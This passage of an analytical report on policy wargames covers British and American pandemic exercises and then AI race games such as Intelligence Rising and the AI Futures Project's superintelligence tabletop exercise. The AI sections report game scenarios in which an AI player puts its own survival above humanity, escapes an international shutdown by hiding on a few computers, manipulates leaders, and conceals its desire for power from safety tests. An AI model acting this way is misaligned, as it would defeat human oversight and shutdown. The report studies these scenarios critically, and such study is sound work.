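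Players in the influenza exercises also had tools that doctors lacked in early 2020. The virus in Crimson Contagion was susceptible to a common class of antiviral drugs, and the government had a stockpiled vaccine that did not match the virus but could serve as a first dose. Officials who have neither drugs nor a vaccine must find out who is infected and keep those people away from everybody else, instead of deciding who gets the supplies first.

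Event 201 simulated a coronavirus pandemic, but finding and isolating infected people was not one of the four problems given to its board. The organisers wanted to show why governments and companies should cooperate, so they chose problems that companies could help with.

Exercise Alice, a much smaller British exercise held in London in February 2016, came closer to what the country needed. It dealt with an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease that had reached South Korea the year before. The scenario started with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had managed to quarantine some 17,000 people, and discussed isolating people in hotels. They drew up 12 actions, including developing a test that laboratories could scale up, preparing a briefing on the South Korean outbreak, and comparing the costs and benefits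 of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

The health department never assigned those actions to anyone. Wormald told the inquiry that the department had partly carried out some of them, but the briefing on South Korea and the planning for quarantine remained unfinished. South Korea had meanwhile built up isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories. It could test people and isolate carriers quickly when COVID-19 arrived in January 2020.

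According to Hallett, nobody in the department or at Public Health England considered Alice and Cygnus together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that was as dangerous as MERS and spread as widely as influenza. The department had commissioned both exercises, and their reports were enough to raise the question, though answering it would have taken some work.

### Why known weaknesses remained

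After Cygnus, the British government considered looking into something like a lockdown, three years before COVID-19, but dropped the idea. In February 2017 a committee of ministers agreed to consider whether people outside essential services should stay at home, and whether more radical measures might control transmission. The next month the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do the work, but the board's work plan left out both ideas, along with planning for different kinds of pandemic.

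The rest of the plan fell behind. The board was supposed to finish by early 2018. In August 2017 the official in charge of civil emergencies, Katharine Hammond, warned that the programme lacked resources, and in April 2018 ministers extended the deadline by a year. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken up much of the staff's time. By January 2020 the programme was two years late, and planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care was incomplete. The ministerial committee had not met since the meeting that started the programme.

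Officials did complete some of the work. They drafted emergency legislation that became the basis for the Coronavirus Bill of March 2020. The Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus* claims that "actions on all 22 recommendations have been taken forward". This is compatible with the inquiry's account, since the department could take an action forward without completing it.

Hancock told the inquiry that hearing about the board had reassured him, because it meant there was a structure to deal with the problems. His reaction suggests that an exercise can make a government less watchful. A minister who hears that officials have tested the system, written a report and set up a board can easily conclude that somebody has fixed it. Hallett similarly thought that the reports had become "an end in themselves".

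The British government already ranked pandemic influenza as the most severe civil emergency risk. Critics of Dark Winter had complained that an exercise does not tell officials how likely a disaster is, but that cannot explain Britain's inaction. Officials believed the danger was real and still gave priority to leaving the European Union, which had a fixed deadline.

The Americans had less time, because HHS finished a draft report only in October 2019 and the final version in January 2020. Nobody could have built a mask industry in those months, but the president could have clarified who was in charge. HHS could not do so itself, because its report was largely about powers that only the White House or Congress could grant. The New York Times disclosed the draft on 19 March 2020. According to HuffPost's summary of the article, the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons.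 The White House had already disbanded its global health security team in a reorganisation a week before Clade X.

Hallett believes that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on the lessons of its exercises. This is more plausible for Alice than for Cygnus. If officials had completed all 22 Cygnus recommendations, hospitals and care homes would probably have coped better, and ministers would have explained their decisions more clearly. But the country would still have had no system for mass testing. Even the actions listed after Alice would have helped only if officials had prepared for many thousands of cases instead of the 50 in the exercise.

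### Secrecy and conspiracy theories

The British government kept the Cygnus report from many of the people who could have used it. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained it only after another organisation went to court in 2020, and heard about Alice only in 2022. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, told the inquiry that knowing about the possible need for quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning". Private care home providers could not learn from Cygnus either. In PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic*, a former senior government source said officials had been reluctant to publish the report because "frankly it would terrify people". It leaked to the Guardian in May 2020, which made the government look as if it had something to hide.

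The organisers of Event 201 publicised their exercise, including its mock television news about a coronavirus, and a real coronavirus appeared in China weeks later. From January 2020, people on social media claimed that the organisers had planned the pandemic, or at least known it was coming. They pointed to the timing, the type of virus and the involvement of the Gates Foundation, which pays for vaccines.

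The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied on its *Event 201* web page that it had modelled a fictional pandemic and had not made a prediction, and that it did not expect the new virus to kill 65 million people. The pages for Event 201 and Clade X now carry a notice that even the inputs to the models were fictional.

The claims were false, and the resemblance was a coincidence. SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause dangerous outbreaks, and in 2017 the World Health Organization listed both among the diseases that most urgently needed research. Anyone designing a plausible pandemic in 2019 might have chosen a coronavirus. The Johns Hopkins centre had also been involved in such exercises since Dark Winter in 2001, so a real pandemic was likely to follow one of them fairly closely. The details did not match either, since the fictional outbreak began on South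 American pig farms.

Still, organisers who publicise an exercise should expect rumours like these. They make the scenario realistic so that players will take it seriously, but people can easily share a realistic news clip without the label that marks it as fictional. The harm from the rumours is hard to judge because people had many other reasons to distrust health officials in 2020. The evidence of harm from secrecy is firmer, since Lloyd could say which plans his members would have changed. On that comparison, the Johns Hopkins centre made the better choice by publicising its exercise.

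### Exercise Pegasus

Hallett recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak to repeated waves. Britain held its largest ever pandemic exercise, Exercise Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. According to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th September 2025* (2025), its three main days covered the emergence of a new disease (18 September), its containment (9 October) and its mitigation (30 October). Every government department took part, along with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland and representatives of local emergency responders.

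The biggest improvement on Cygnus was that the exercise began as the disease emerged. It had a phase devoted to containment, so players had to think about stopping transmission as well as treating the sick. It still used only one disease. In UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), the government says that the lessons will apply to a range of diseases and ways of spreading. That may be true of the lessons about who contacts whom, but officials had also trusted influenza plans to work for other diseases. The only way to find out whether the other lessons apply is to ask how each decision would change if the disease spread differently.

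The government used early findings from Pegasus in its 2026 pandemic strategy. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* puts the investment at about £1 billion and notes that the strategy replaces the 2011 influenza strategy. National Health Executive reports that the plans include stronger mass testing and contact tracing services, larger stocks of laboratory chemicals, and a draft "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" with legal options for different pathogens. Hallett had already called for a testing and tracing system that could expand quickly, so it is hard to tell how many of these measures came from Pegasus.

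A full report on the results should make that clearer. In *Inquiry Recommendations*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asks governments to publish a report within three months of an exercise, along with an action plan. Live play in the first three phases of Pegasus ended in early November 2025, so a report on them would have been due in February 2026. The government instead scheduled a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026. In Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026), a minister promised the report for "this winter", apparently meaning the winter after that final phase.

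## Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about an AI race

Designers of pandemic exercises could study earlier outbreaks, but the arrival of AGI had no precedent. In July 2017 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, tried acting it out with Shahar Avin, a visitor from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival. According to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's web page about the game that grew out of this session, the role-play had three players and "did not end well".

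Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox joined Avin in developing the idea. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), the three wrote that researchers had not yet used role-play to study the future of AI, and urged others to try it. They argued that the subject met Parson's conditions for a useful game because the outcome depends on decisions that several parties make in response to one another, nobody can list all the options, and many complicated organisations may have to work together. They also cited experiments in which people who acted out a conflict together predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in each side's place. Researchers could check those predictions against what had really happened, which nobody can yet do for a race to AGI.

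### From free role-play to fixed rules

In the first two years, players chose their own roles, from presidents and chief executives to advocacy groups, and could try anything. A game had four to eight turns, each covering one or two years, and its scenario began between 2020 and 2028. Players negotiated and acted in private and in public. The facilitator, who acted as the control team, then told them how the world had changed, deciding most outcomes by judgment. The designers wanted moves to be realistic but not timid, so as a rule of thumb, one action in ten was to be something the player thought only 10 percent likely.

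In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent, though a universal basic income kept most people content. China was preparing to settle 10,000 people on Mars. Someone had built AGI, and sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 percent.

By early 2020 the project had held more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 participants. The games covered subjects including espionage, unemployment and religion, but each developed differently, and the designers found it hard to see patterns. RAND's Day After team had avoided free play for the same reason. Avin and his colleagues kept free play but added rules. In September 2019 they met a larger group in Oxford for five days and produced a structured game for eight players, two for each of four organisations. It had a set of technologies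 to discover, and dice decided whether research succeeded.

Players of this version sometimes found the choice of research projects overwhelming and picked at random. When the pandemic forced the game online in 2020, the designers simplified the technologies and added formal conditions for winning and losing. In-person games resumed in 2022. The online rules changed little until 2024. The main study of the game, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), is based on these rules.

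### The rules

The standard game has four teams: the American and Chinese governments, an American technology company (Microsoft or Alphabet, which owns Google) and a Chinese one (Tencent or Baidu). Each round represents two years and takes about half an hour. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for briefing players, lists four to six rounds, though CSER describes games that often cover ten to fourteen years. A session takes about four hours, including introductions and a discussion at the end.

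Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence over opinion and law), cyber power and budget. It also has a stock of AI talent, which represents researchers, data and computing power combined. In every round, a team assigns all its talent to research or to products and chooses two policy actions, at least one of which must be public. The actions can be anything the players think of. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have chosen. The facilitator then works out all the results at once and tells players privately about secret moves.

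The facilitator settles uncertain actions with six-sided dice, and a five or a six is a success. If one success is enough, a team rolling *n* dice succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 33 percent with one die, 56 percent with two and 70 percent with three. The facilitator still has to decide what an unusual action would require and what follows from it, so the game combines rigid and free adjudication.

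Research follows a technology tree, a chart in which teams must discover earlier technologies before they can pursue later ones. The tree has two branches, one for AI that models the world and handles language, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each discovery opens up products and capabilities. For example, a first-level card for a general language model adds one to a team's talent, and the follow-up card for automated propaganda adds one to its soft power.

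At the fourth and last level, a team can build what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. This can be either AGI, which in this game means a system that pursues goals of its own accord, or Comprehensive AI Services, the engineer Eric Drexler's term for a collection of specialised systems that together can do any task.

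Safety research is in the same tree and uses the same talent, so a company that assigns people to it has fewer for the next breakthrough. When a team deploys transformative AI, a dice roll usually decides whether the system is safe, even if the team has done all the safety research it could. Facilitators have judged this in different ways.

AI products can also cause "concerns", such as disinformation or unemployment, which players may use their actions to address. Neglected concerns and hostile acts reduce global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10. The United States holds an election every second round, and the facilitator considers the state of the country before rolling a die to decide the result. If the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each team whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is harder if the players put effort into verification.

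A team wins by safely developing transformative AI, or by getting one of its powers or its budget three points above the next highest and keeping it there for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team develops transformative AI without sufficient safety measures.

### One turn

The turn below is invented, but most of its moves come from examples by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. The game is in its third round, and global stability is 6.

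Alphabet publicly opens a research centre in Africa to attract talent and launches a product that automates office work. It secretly assigns its remaining researchers to the next level of language technology. The American government publicly offers more visas to AI researchers. The Chinese government announces an investment in chip factories and secretly orders its hackers to break into Alphabet and copy its research. Tencent's players, who have been sitting with the Chinese government team, announce a scholarship programme and put their talent into safety research.

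The facilitator gives the hackers three dice, which come up two, three and five. The five is a success, so the Chinese players learn privately that they have Alphabet's latest work. Alphabet's research roll also succeeds, and its players learn that the next level is open to them, but nobody tells them about the theft. Then the facilitator describes the two years to the whole room. Researchers have moved to the United States, and Alphabet's budget has grown, but its product has put many office workers out of a job. No team had prepared for that, so global stability drops to 5.

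In the fourth round, Tencent publicly announces a technology that Alphabet thought nobody else was close to. Alphabet's players had planned to spend this round on safety, but with a rival so close, they move their researchers back to the race. The American team has an election coming and uses one of its two actions on unemployment. The hackers' success has changed what every team does, though only the Chinese players know about it.

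### Forty-three games

The 2025 study covers 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling nearly 200 hours of play. Avin helped run 20 of them, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15. Five games, with 20 to 60 players each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI. The others had 4 to 20 players, usually in teams of two or three.

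| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and other non-governmental organisations | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Other training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 5 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

An earlier version of the study, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues' *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), lists every game and marks 22 as paid. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and eight entirely online. At least 39 included people who worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so, and such professionals made up more than half of the players in at least 10. None of the listed groups is a government department, so the study is better evidence of how people who care about AI policy imagine officials than of how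 officials behave.

Its data are the memories of the three facilitators. After each game they were supposed to fill in a form describing what had happened and rating the importance of eleven themes, such as espionage or agreements between states, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator had also written a report for the client. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator back the forms he had filled in, as a reminder. Each facilitator then separately listed lessons for policymakers, recurring patterns and ways his own views had changed. Finally, Saeri led a session in which the three sorted their answers into groups.

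The three sensibly wrote their lists separately, but they had been exchanging experiences for years, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their recollections are not independent. People also tend to remember dramatic games better than dull ones. The 17 forms could have provided a partial check, but the study gives no tally of the eleven ratings, so most of its frequencies are expressed in words such as "often".

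| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| A team that was ready to deploy transformative AI delayed because of safety | Never, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost all games |
| China seized Taiwan's leading chip factories | About a third of the most recent games |
| Somebody stole AI models or research secrets | Among the most common events in all games |
| At least one team championed AI safety | Almost every game |
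| States raced through companies they supported | Most games |
| Companies advanced faster than governments could respond | Most games |
| States raced each other directly, often after nationalising companies | "A large minority" |
| The team or alliance in second place attacked the leader | "Quite a few" |
| The teams agreed to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly | A few, and usually at least one party cheated |
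| Somebody used nuclear weapons | A few |

The first row is probably the most reliable, because the facilitators asked the players directly and would likely remember a team that said yes.

### Racing, treaties and theft

Companies in the game spent much of the negotiating time persuading both governments that safety mattered, then put most of their talent into reaching the next level. As transformative AI came within reach, they hurriedly filled the gaps in their safety research or tried to get governments to pay for it.

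More than one team often finished on the last turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and a single failure spoiled the outcome for everybody. If each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe, all would be safe 64 percent of the time with two teams and only 51 percent with three. A race in this game can therefore be dangerous even when each team is fairly careful.

Many games did not get that far peacefully. A team or alliance that was about to lose tended to attack the leader, because it feared that AI would give the leader permanent control. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that watching this made them much more worried about a war over AI. They came to think that each side needs a credible promise that it will keep its independence even if it loses the race.

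Agreements were rare and fragile. Teams usually began to negotiate only near the end, when they had little time to settle anything, and then some of them cheated. Microsoft, for example, might sign a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research was complete, then carry on in secret. In the games that went well, states generally cooperated, and teams often agreed to pause before anyone built transformative AI, though no single team ever held back a system it had finished. The facilitators concede that these agreed pauses were perhaps less realistic than what players did in other games.

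Theft of AI research did much to undermine both races and treaties. Often one alliance led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, and the alliance with more cyber power could steal the other's research on the final turn. Players who had spent several hours building a lead found they had failed to protect it. The facilitators noticed that a build-up of cyber power was more destabilising than a military one, possibly because teams could do it in secret. It also seemed to break fewer taboos.

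Crises over Taiwan arose because its largest chipmaker, TSMC, produces most of the advanced chips that AI companies need. When China seized TSMC's factories, Western companies fell behind, and in some games China restarted production for its own use. In other games, China blockaded the island. These crises slowed AI progress but did not stop it, and the study does not describe them as decisive for the outcome.

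Chinese company players usually worked with the Chinese government team, and often spent most of the game at the same table, without being told to. American companies instead bargained with their government for favourable rules or money, sometimes refused to build autonomous weapons, and more often acted without its knowledge. Near the end of the game, the American government sometimes set up a joint venture with a company, but the company usually still decided when to deploy the AI.

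The study also portrays China as steadier than the United States and at least as careful about safety. It describes elections that replaced a Democratic president with a Republican as particularly damaging to trust between states. Over the years the researchers became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that an agreement protected Western countries' independence. This view of China is the study's weakest inference, because most of the players were European or American and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. Even Americans struggled to switch from playing one party's president to playing the other's. Bloomfield had raised the same difficulty about Americans who played the Soviet Union in the 1950s. The players' behaviour is evidence of what educated Westerners think Beijing would do, so it should not have changed anyone's view of Beijing very much.

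### Did the players make the race dangerous, or did the rules?

The designers say that the rules shaped much of what happened in the games. They built the game so that companies "will race ahead" and cause problems for states unless governments act early. They also made AI progress faster than they themselves expected, so that players would conclude that it might be faster than they had assumed. They had a practical reason for this too, because if transformative AI arrived only in 2050 or 2100, players would have to act in a political world that nobody can describe. Avin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they pointed out this bias in every debriefing.

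So the finding that companies outpaced governments largely results from the game's design. The limit of two actions adds to the effect, since a real government can do more than two things in two years. But the players in government roles, by their own choice, seldom acted early when they had the chance, and mostly responded to the most recent problem.

Other findings have similar origins. American teams rarely managed to nationalise a company outright, but the facilitators made them roll extra dice to represent Congress and the courts, because they assumed that full nationalisation was unacceptable in the West. A team with a three-point lead in cyber power wins unless somebody stops it within a turn, so the others have a strong reason to attack. Even the refusal to delay transformative AI is weaker evidence than it looks, because a team that holds it back on the last turn gives up its best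 chance of winning and has no later turn in which to benefit from its caution.

Some of the players' behaviour is harder to attribute to the rules. The 2020 paper describes the game before it had formal victory conditions. In almost all games, players already pursued every more advanced technology they had the resources for, even when its value was unclear or earlier advances had caused trouble. The game still encouraged this, because climbing the technology tree was the main thing a company could do, but nobody had promised players a win for it. The closeness of the Chinese teams was also the players' idea, though it may only reflect a common Western view of China.

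I therefore read the main result as conditional. If AI advances quickly and whoever develops advanced AI first can dominate the rest, people who know about the risks will still race, and will often break the agreements they make to avoid racing. The result is not evidence that either condition holds.

The designers have some support for the first condition. They report "to our chagrin" that the accelerated schedule proved more accurate than they had expected, and they consider the tree a reasonable approximation of progress up to 2024. But this is their assessment of their own work, and they haven't published a scorecard. They also acknowledge that the game simulated some things less well. It concentrated on large firms, while start-ups developed many of the most innovative systems. The designers had expected the rise of companies that release their models openly, but found it difficult to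 simulate. Even an accurate schedule wouldn't show whether the winner could dominate everyone else.

Changing one rule at a time would show how much each contributes. Some groups could play with a slower technology tree, or without the victory for outright power, and the facilitators could count how often the runner-up attacked. The designers came close to such a test in 2023, when they added a "policy tree" based on research into governing advanced AI. Government players had often struggled to think of effective policies. Comparing games with and without the policy tree could have shown whether it helped them, but the study leaves out the games that used it.

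Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose that the same three people designed the game, ran it, supplied the data and wrote the paper. They describe themselves as similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and admit to "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". Their players were mostly young, educated and well-off Europeans and North Americans. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to build their own games so that researchers can compare the results. At least two teams, at the AI Futures Project and RAND, have done so. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes RAND's game, which is about the effect of AGI on relations between states.

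The limitations matter less for teaching, which was always a main purpose. CSER lists making transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" as one of the game's functions. The facilitators report that players' beliefs often changed a great deal, but this is only their impression, and they say a separate study using surveys and interviews is under way. Levine's objection to crisis games applies here with some force. A player may learn that a stolen model can undo years of work, which is a good reason to take security seriously, but may also leave convinced that AI will transform the world within a decade, which was only an assumption the designers built into the game.

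### Since 2025

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* reported in March 2025 that the company teams could now include OpenAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Gruetzemacher said that a full game took four to five hours and that attempts to make it much shorter had failed. He hoped to run it for officials in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration, to persuade them that developing AI safely required some cooperation. That is a reasonable aim for teaching, but an official who wants to test whether cooperation is necessary would need a game whose designers had not already decided that it is.

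Players have also made their own versions. *AGI development role-playing game*, an online post by someone who enjoyed Intelligence Rising, describes a simpler game with five rounds. After the last round, the organisers may reveal what each group did in secret.

Technology Strategy Roleplay, a British charity founded in 2022, now owns Intelligence Rising and also works on other games. At a session in June 2026, it joined Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to present Science 2030, a role-playing game about the next five years of AI in scientific research (SXSW London, *Decision-Making at the Edge*, 2026). Gruetzemacher and colleagues had suggested the year before that policymakers might learn more from narrower games than from another one about the whole race, and Science 2030 is closer to what they recommended.

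## The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise on superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, runs an exercise in which one player acts as the AI. It covers the months in which AI systems take over improving AI and become superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at almost every intellectual task. Nobody plays the AI in Intelligence Rising, and that game is nearly over once a team deploys a transformative system. The AI Futures Project's exercise starts shortly before that point.

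The exercise is closely tied to *AI 2027*, a forecast that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. The forecast is a detailed story in which AI speeds up its own development and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. In one ending the race continues and people lose control of the AI, and in the other the leading company slows down and keeps control. Players in the exercise start from a similar position and may reach either ending or a different one.

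The group calls this a tabletop exercise, but it is a wargame by Perla's definition, and the AI player may be working against everyone else.

### Roles, rounds and dice

Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025) describes the exercise from the perspective of the player who took the role of the AI. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, published it that June in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, with the subtitle "My afternoon as a rogue artificial intelligence".

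A dozen people sat around a conference table with a facilitator from the AI Futures Project. Two played the US president and his chief of staff. Another played the whole "AI safety ecosystem", the researchers and advocates who try to make AI safe. The organisers had picked each person for a particular role and expected them to draw on their experience in fields such as AI and national security. Each 30-minute round covered a few months.

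Research followed the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, so Adler's character became more capable each round, including at training its own successors. Breakthroughs happen automatically, without the roll for success used in Intelligence Rising, unless the players do something drastic, such as agreeing to a worldwide pause.

The person playing the AI rolls dice at the start to determine its values, because the designers believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. Adler's AI had no malice, but it would choose its own survival over the good of humanity if it had to pick one. He notes that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be.

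The organisers choose the odds for that roll, and the odds have a large effect on how the games end. If the dice make the AI hostile in two games out of three, and the players never manage to stop a hostile AI, two thirds of the games will end in a takeover, and that figure will reflect the odds the organisers chose. A claim that the AI usually wins is therefore hard to interpret without knowing those odds.

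The facilitator decides most of the rest by judgment, as the umpire did in Verdy's free wargame, but with much less time. If a facilitator divided a 30-minute round equally among a dozen players, each would get two and a half minutes. A participant who commented on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, an online discussion of a similar game, wanted to trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies, but it seemed "limited by the Game Master's time to make quick ad-hoc calls". They had spent more than six hours on the AI Futures Project's exercise and thought they had learned about as much from the other game in an hour and a half.

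Other organisers now run the exercise too. The announcement for a session in Montréal, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, lists roles including the US government, China, the press, and the leadership and safety team of a leading AI company. Play goes month by month from January 2028, when an American company has just built an AI that can work like a remote employee and program as well as the company's best engineers. In the original scenario, AI was already superhuman by then. The organisers have moved the starting date, but the exercise still assumes that rapid acceleration follows.

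### A worldwide shutdown that came too late

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, recounts one exercise in Washington. The players included well-known AI thinkers and current and former government employees. During the game, the AI went rogue so openly that nobody could doubt the danger, which the post calls "the biggest warning shot we could hope for". The players then shut the AI down internationally and unplugged all the servers, as many people who worry about AI would want governments to do.

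But they needed a few months to finish, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. In the discussion at the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and gain power, so they counted the game as a loss. They thought it might manipulate people, hack into systems, or do something they would never think of.

In the game, the players took months over the shutdown, and the AI got away. They then decided among themselves that it would win, and many of them may have believed this about superintelligence before they arrived. Levine's objection to crisis games applies even more strongly to this ending, because nobody played it out.

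The delay is more useful because people outside the game can investigate it. They can ask how long governments would take to find and switch off the world's large data centres, and whether a company would notice if somebody copied its model to another machine. A player who had assumed that an AI can be unplugged in an afternoon would learn from the answers.

The post's writer questions the shutdown because switching off every AI also removed the systems that might have competed with the rogue one. The players then acted as if they had unlimited time to build better AIs. Other AIs might have contained the rogue one, though the writer worries that people would have had to give them a lot of power. The facilitator could have returned the game to the point of the shutdown, as RAND's political game allowed, and let the players keep a few trusted systems running.

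### Which government wants to pause

Another participant played two versions of the exercise. In one, the American leadership was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the participant expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, called "Optimal China", the Chinese leadership was worried and competent. It found both a catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable, and the AIs won easily.

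The participant thought the difference came from bargaining power. When the United States proposes a pause, China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future, because otherwise it will probably lose the race. When China proposes one, the United States can refuse because it has more computing power, and keep racing at some risk of an AI takeover. In this game, China could not even persuade Brazil to support its counterproposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose Washington. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. But it had little time, because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

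This is weak evidence about China. Each version was played only once, and the AI's goals and some of the players may also have differed. Starting with an unusually wise and capable president also makes success more likely. But the argument about bargaining power doesn't depend on who won. Someone who never played can examine it and object, for example, that China might threaten Taiwan's chip factories to get Washington to negotiate.

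The AI in the "Optimal China" game wanted power but observed some ethical limits. The companies' safety tests missed its desire for power because they looked mainly for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would not have committed. The AI also cared about following its published rules, and the players used OpenAI's real document on how its models should behave as those rules. The document gave weight to an operator's instructions to the model, so during a power struggle inside one American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions.

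Somebody in the same game destroyed data centres with conventional missiles. This made Taiwan more important, because each month's output of new chips was now a larger share of the world's remaining stock. If half the stock is destroyed, that share doubles. Schelling hoped games would turn up overlooked consequences like this one, which can be checked with arithmetic alone.

The game's lesson about persuasion is harder to check. One participant came away thinking that AIs could take over early in the game, before they were superhuman at persuasion, by advising everyone who mattered and exploiting their quarrels. But the participant was unsure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercise.

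### From game to forecast and back

The AI Futures Project used the games to write its forecast. According to *AI 2027*, about 25 exercises informed the scenario, along with feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI or its governance. The credits on the AI 2027 website give the number of exercises only as "more than a dozen", with hundreds of different participants. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the story through to an ending, scrapped it and started again. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending and added the hopeful branch after finishing the other one.

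The finished scenario then set the pace and starting position for later games, which opens the method to the objection that it is circular. Suppose the players in the early games expected governments to race, and the scenario therefore had them racing. Later players, some of whom have read the scenario, start in the middle of that race and continue it. Their behaviour seems to confirm the forecast, but it may only reflect what the first players assumed. The games also never test the speed of AI progress, because the facilitator sets it.

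The group defends scenarios by arguing that concrete detail exposes mistakes. Once a scenario specifies who does what and when, a critic can ask what would happen if the company's chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator, or if making AI safe turned out to be much harder than the writers assumed. In another scenario, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers, but found an inconsistency in this plan when writing it out. Games can also expose mistakes, since a player told to carry out an implausible step may refuse or find that it fails.

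This answers part of the objection well. Players depart from the script, as they did in Washington, where a worldwide shutdown led to a defeat that resembles neither of the written endings. A forecaster who watches 25 groups will probably notice some steps that real people would not take. But the group's own example of a mistake came from writing a scenario, which doesn't require a dozen people and an afternoon. Finding mistakes in a forecast also doesn't show that the rest of it is right.

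Players can also overlook plausible moves. A reader of *AI 2027* suggested strategies that the factions in the story might have tried. A member of the team replied that none of this had happened in their wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination, and called it the best objection they had received. This reverses Schelling's argument for games, since a single reader thought of plausible moves that the players in all the games had missed. It also suggests that a move's absence from the games is weak evidence that nobody would make it in reality.

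A comment on the AI Futures Project's blog complained that the scenario relied on tabletop exercises and expert feedback but had not gone through traditional peer review. Reviewers could hardly assess the games without records of them. Publishing a list of the games, with the result of each AI player's roll, the facilitator's main rulings and the ending, would help more than peer review. The group does not seem to have published such a list. Gruetzemacher and colleagues at least reported roughly how often each kind of event occurred in their games.

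Another way to break the circle would be to give players a different starting position. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals wargame* shows that outsiders can do this. The organisation, which is concerned with animal welfare, first ran the original exercise unchanged to learn how it worked, then wrote a new scenario about animals. In a later version in Warsaw, participants played governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins and animal advocates over four rounds and three hours. Somebody could also write a version in which AI progress slows in 2028, and see whether the players still race and whether they agree on a pause.

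Since publishing *AI 2027*, the group has graded its early predictions against events. These grades apply to the scenario, not to the players' judgment in the games. Players could misjudge how a president would react to growing AI abilities even if the forecast of that growth is right, or judge the reaction correctly even if everything happens five years later than forecast. The grades are still relevant to the games because the forecast determines how much time the players have. China's failure in the second pause game would mean less if superintelligence actually took four years to arrive instead of nine months.

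### The online version

In 2025 the AI Futures Project advertised for a developer to build an online version of the exercise. The advertisement, *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, says the goal is for millions of people to play eventually. Language models could act as the other characters, so the game would not need a facilitator. The team expected the online version to look and feel very different from the in-person one, but to "successfully convey similar content".

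That phrase describes a teaching tool, but an online game could also be useful for research if it recorded every decision. The team could then vary the odds on the AI's values or the speed of progress and compare thousands of games. Before relying on the results, they would have to check whether language models behave like the officials they play.

People who replied to the advertisement offered to compose music, find teenage testers and help with the programming. One recommended designing the online version for several players from the start, so that any mix of people and language models could play. Another said that his group had spent a couple of months on a single-player exercise. A would-be developer asked where the existing rules were written down, because *AI 2027* contained "precious little mechanical information". The team does not appear to have released an online version since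 then.

The in-person exercise has reached far fewer people than the online version is meant to. More than 200 people, including experts and policymakers, have taken part, according to a profile of the project by SHRM, the American association for human resources professionals. Over 25 games, that would be about eight new people per game. The figure may leave out sessions that other organisations arrange themselves, such as those in Montréal and Warsaw.

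## RAND's Day After exercises on artificial general intelligence

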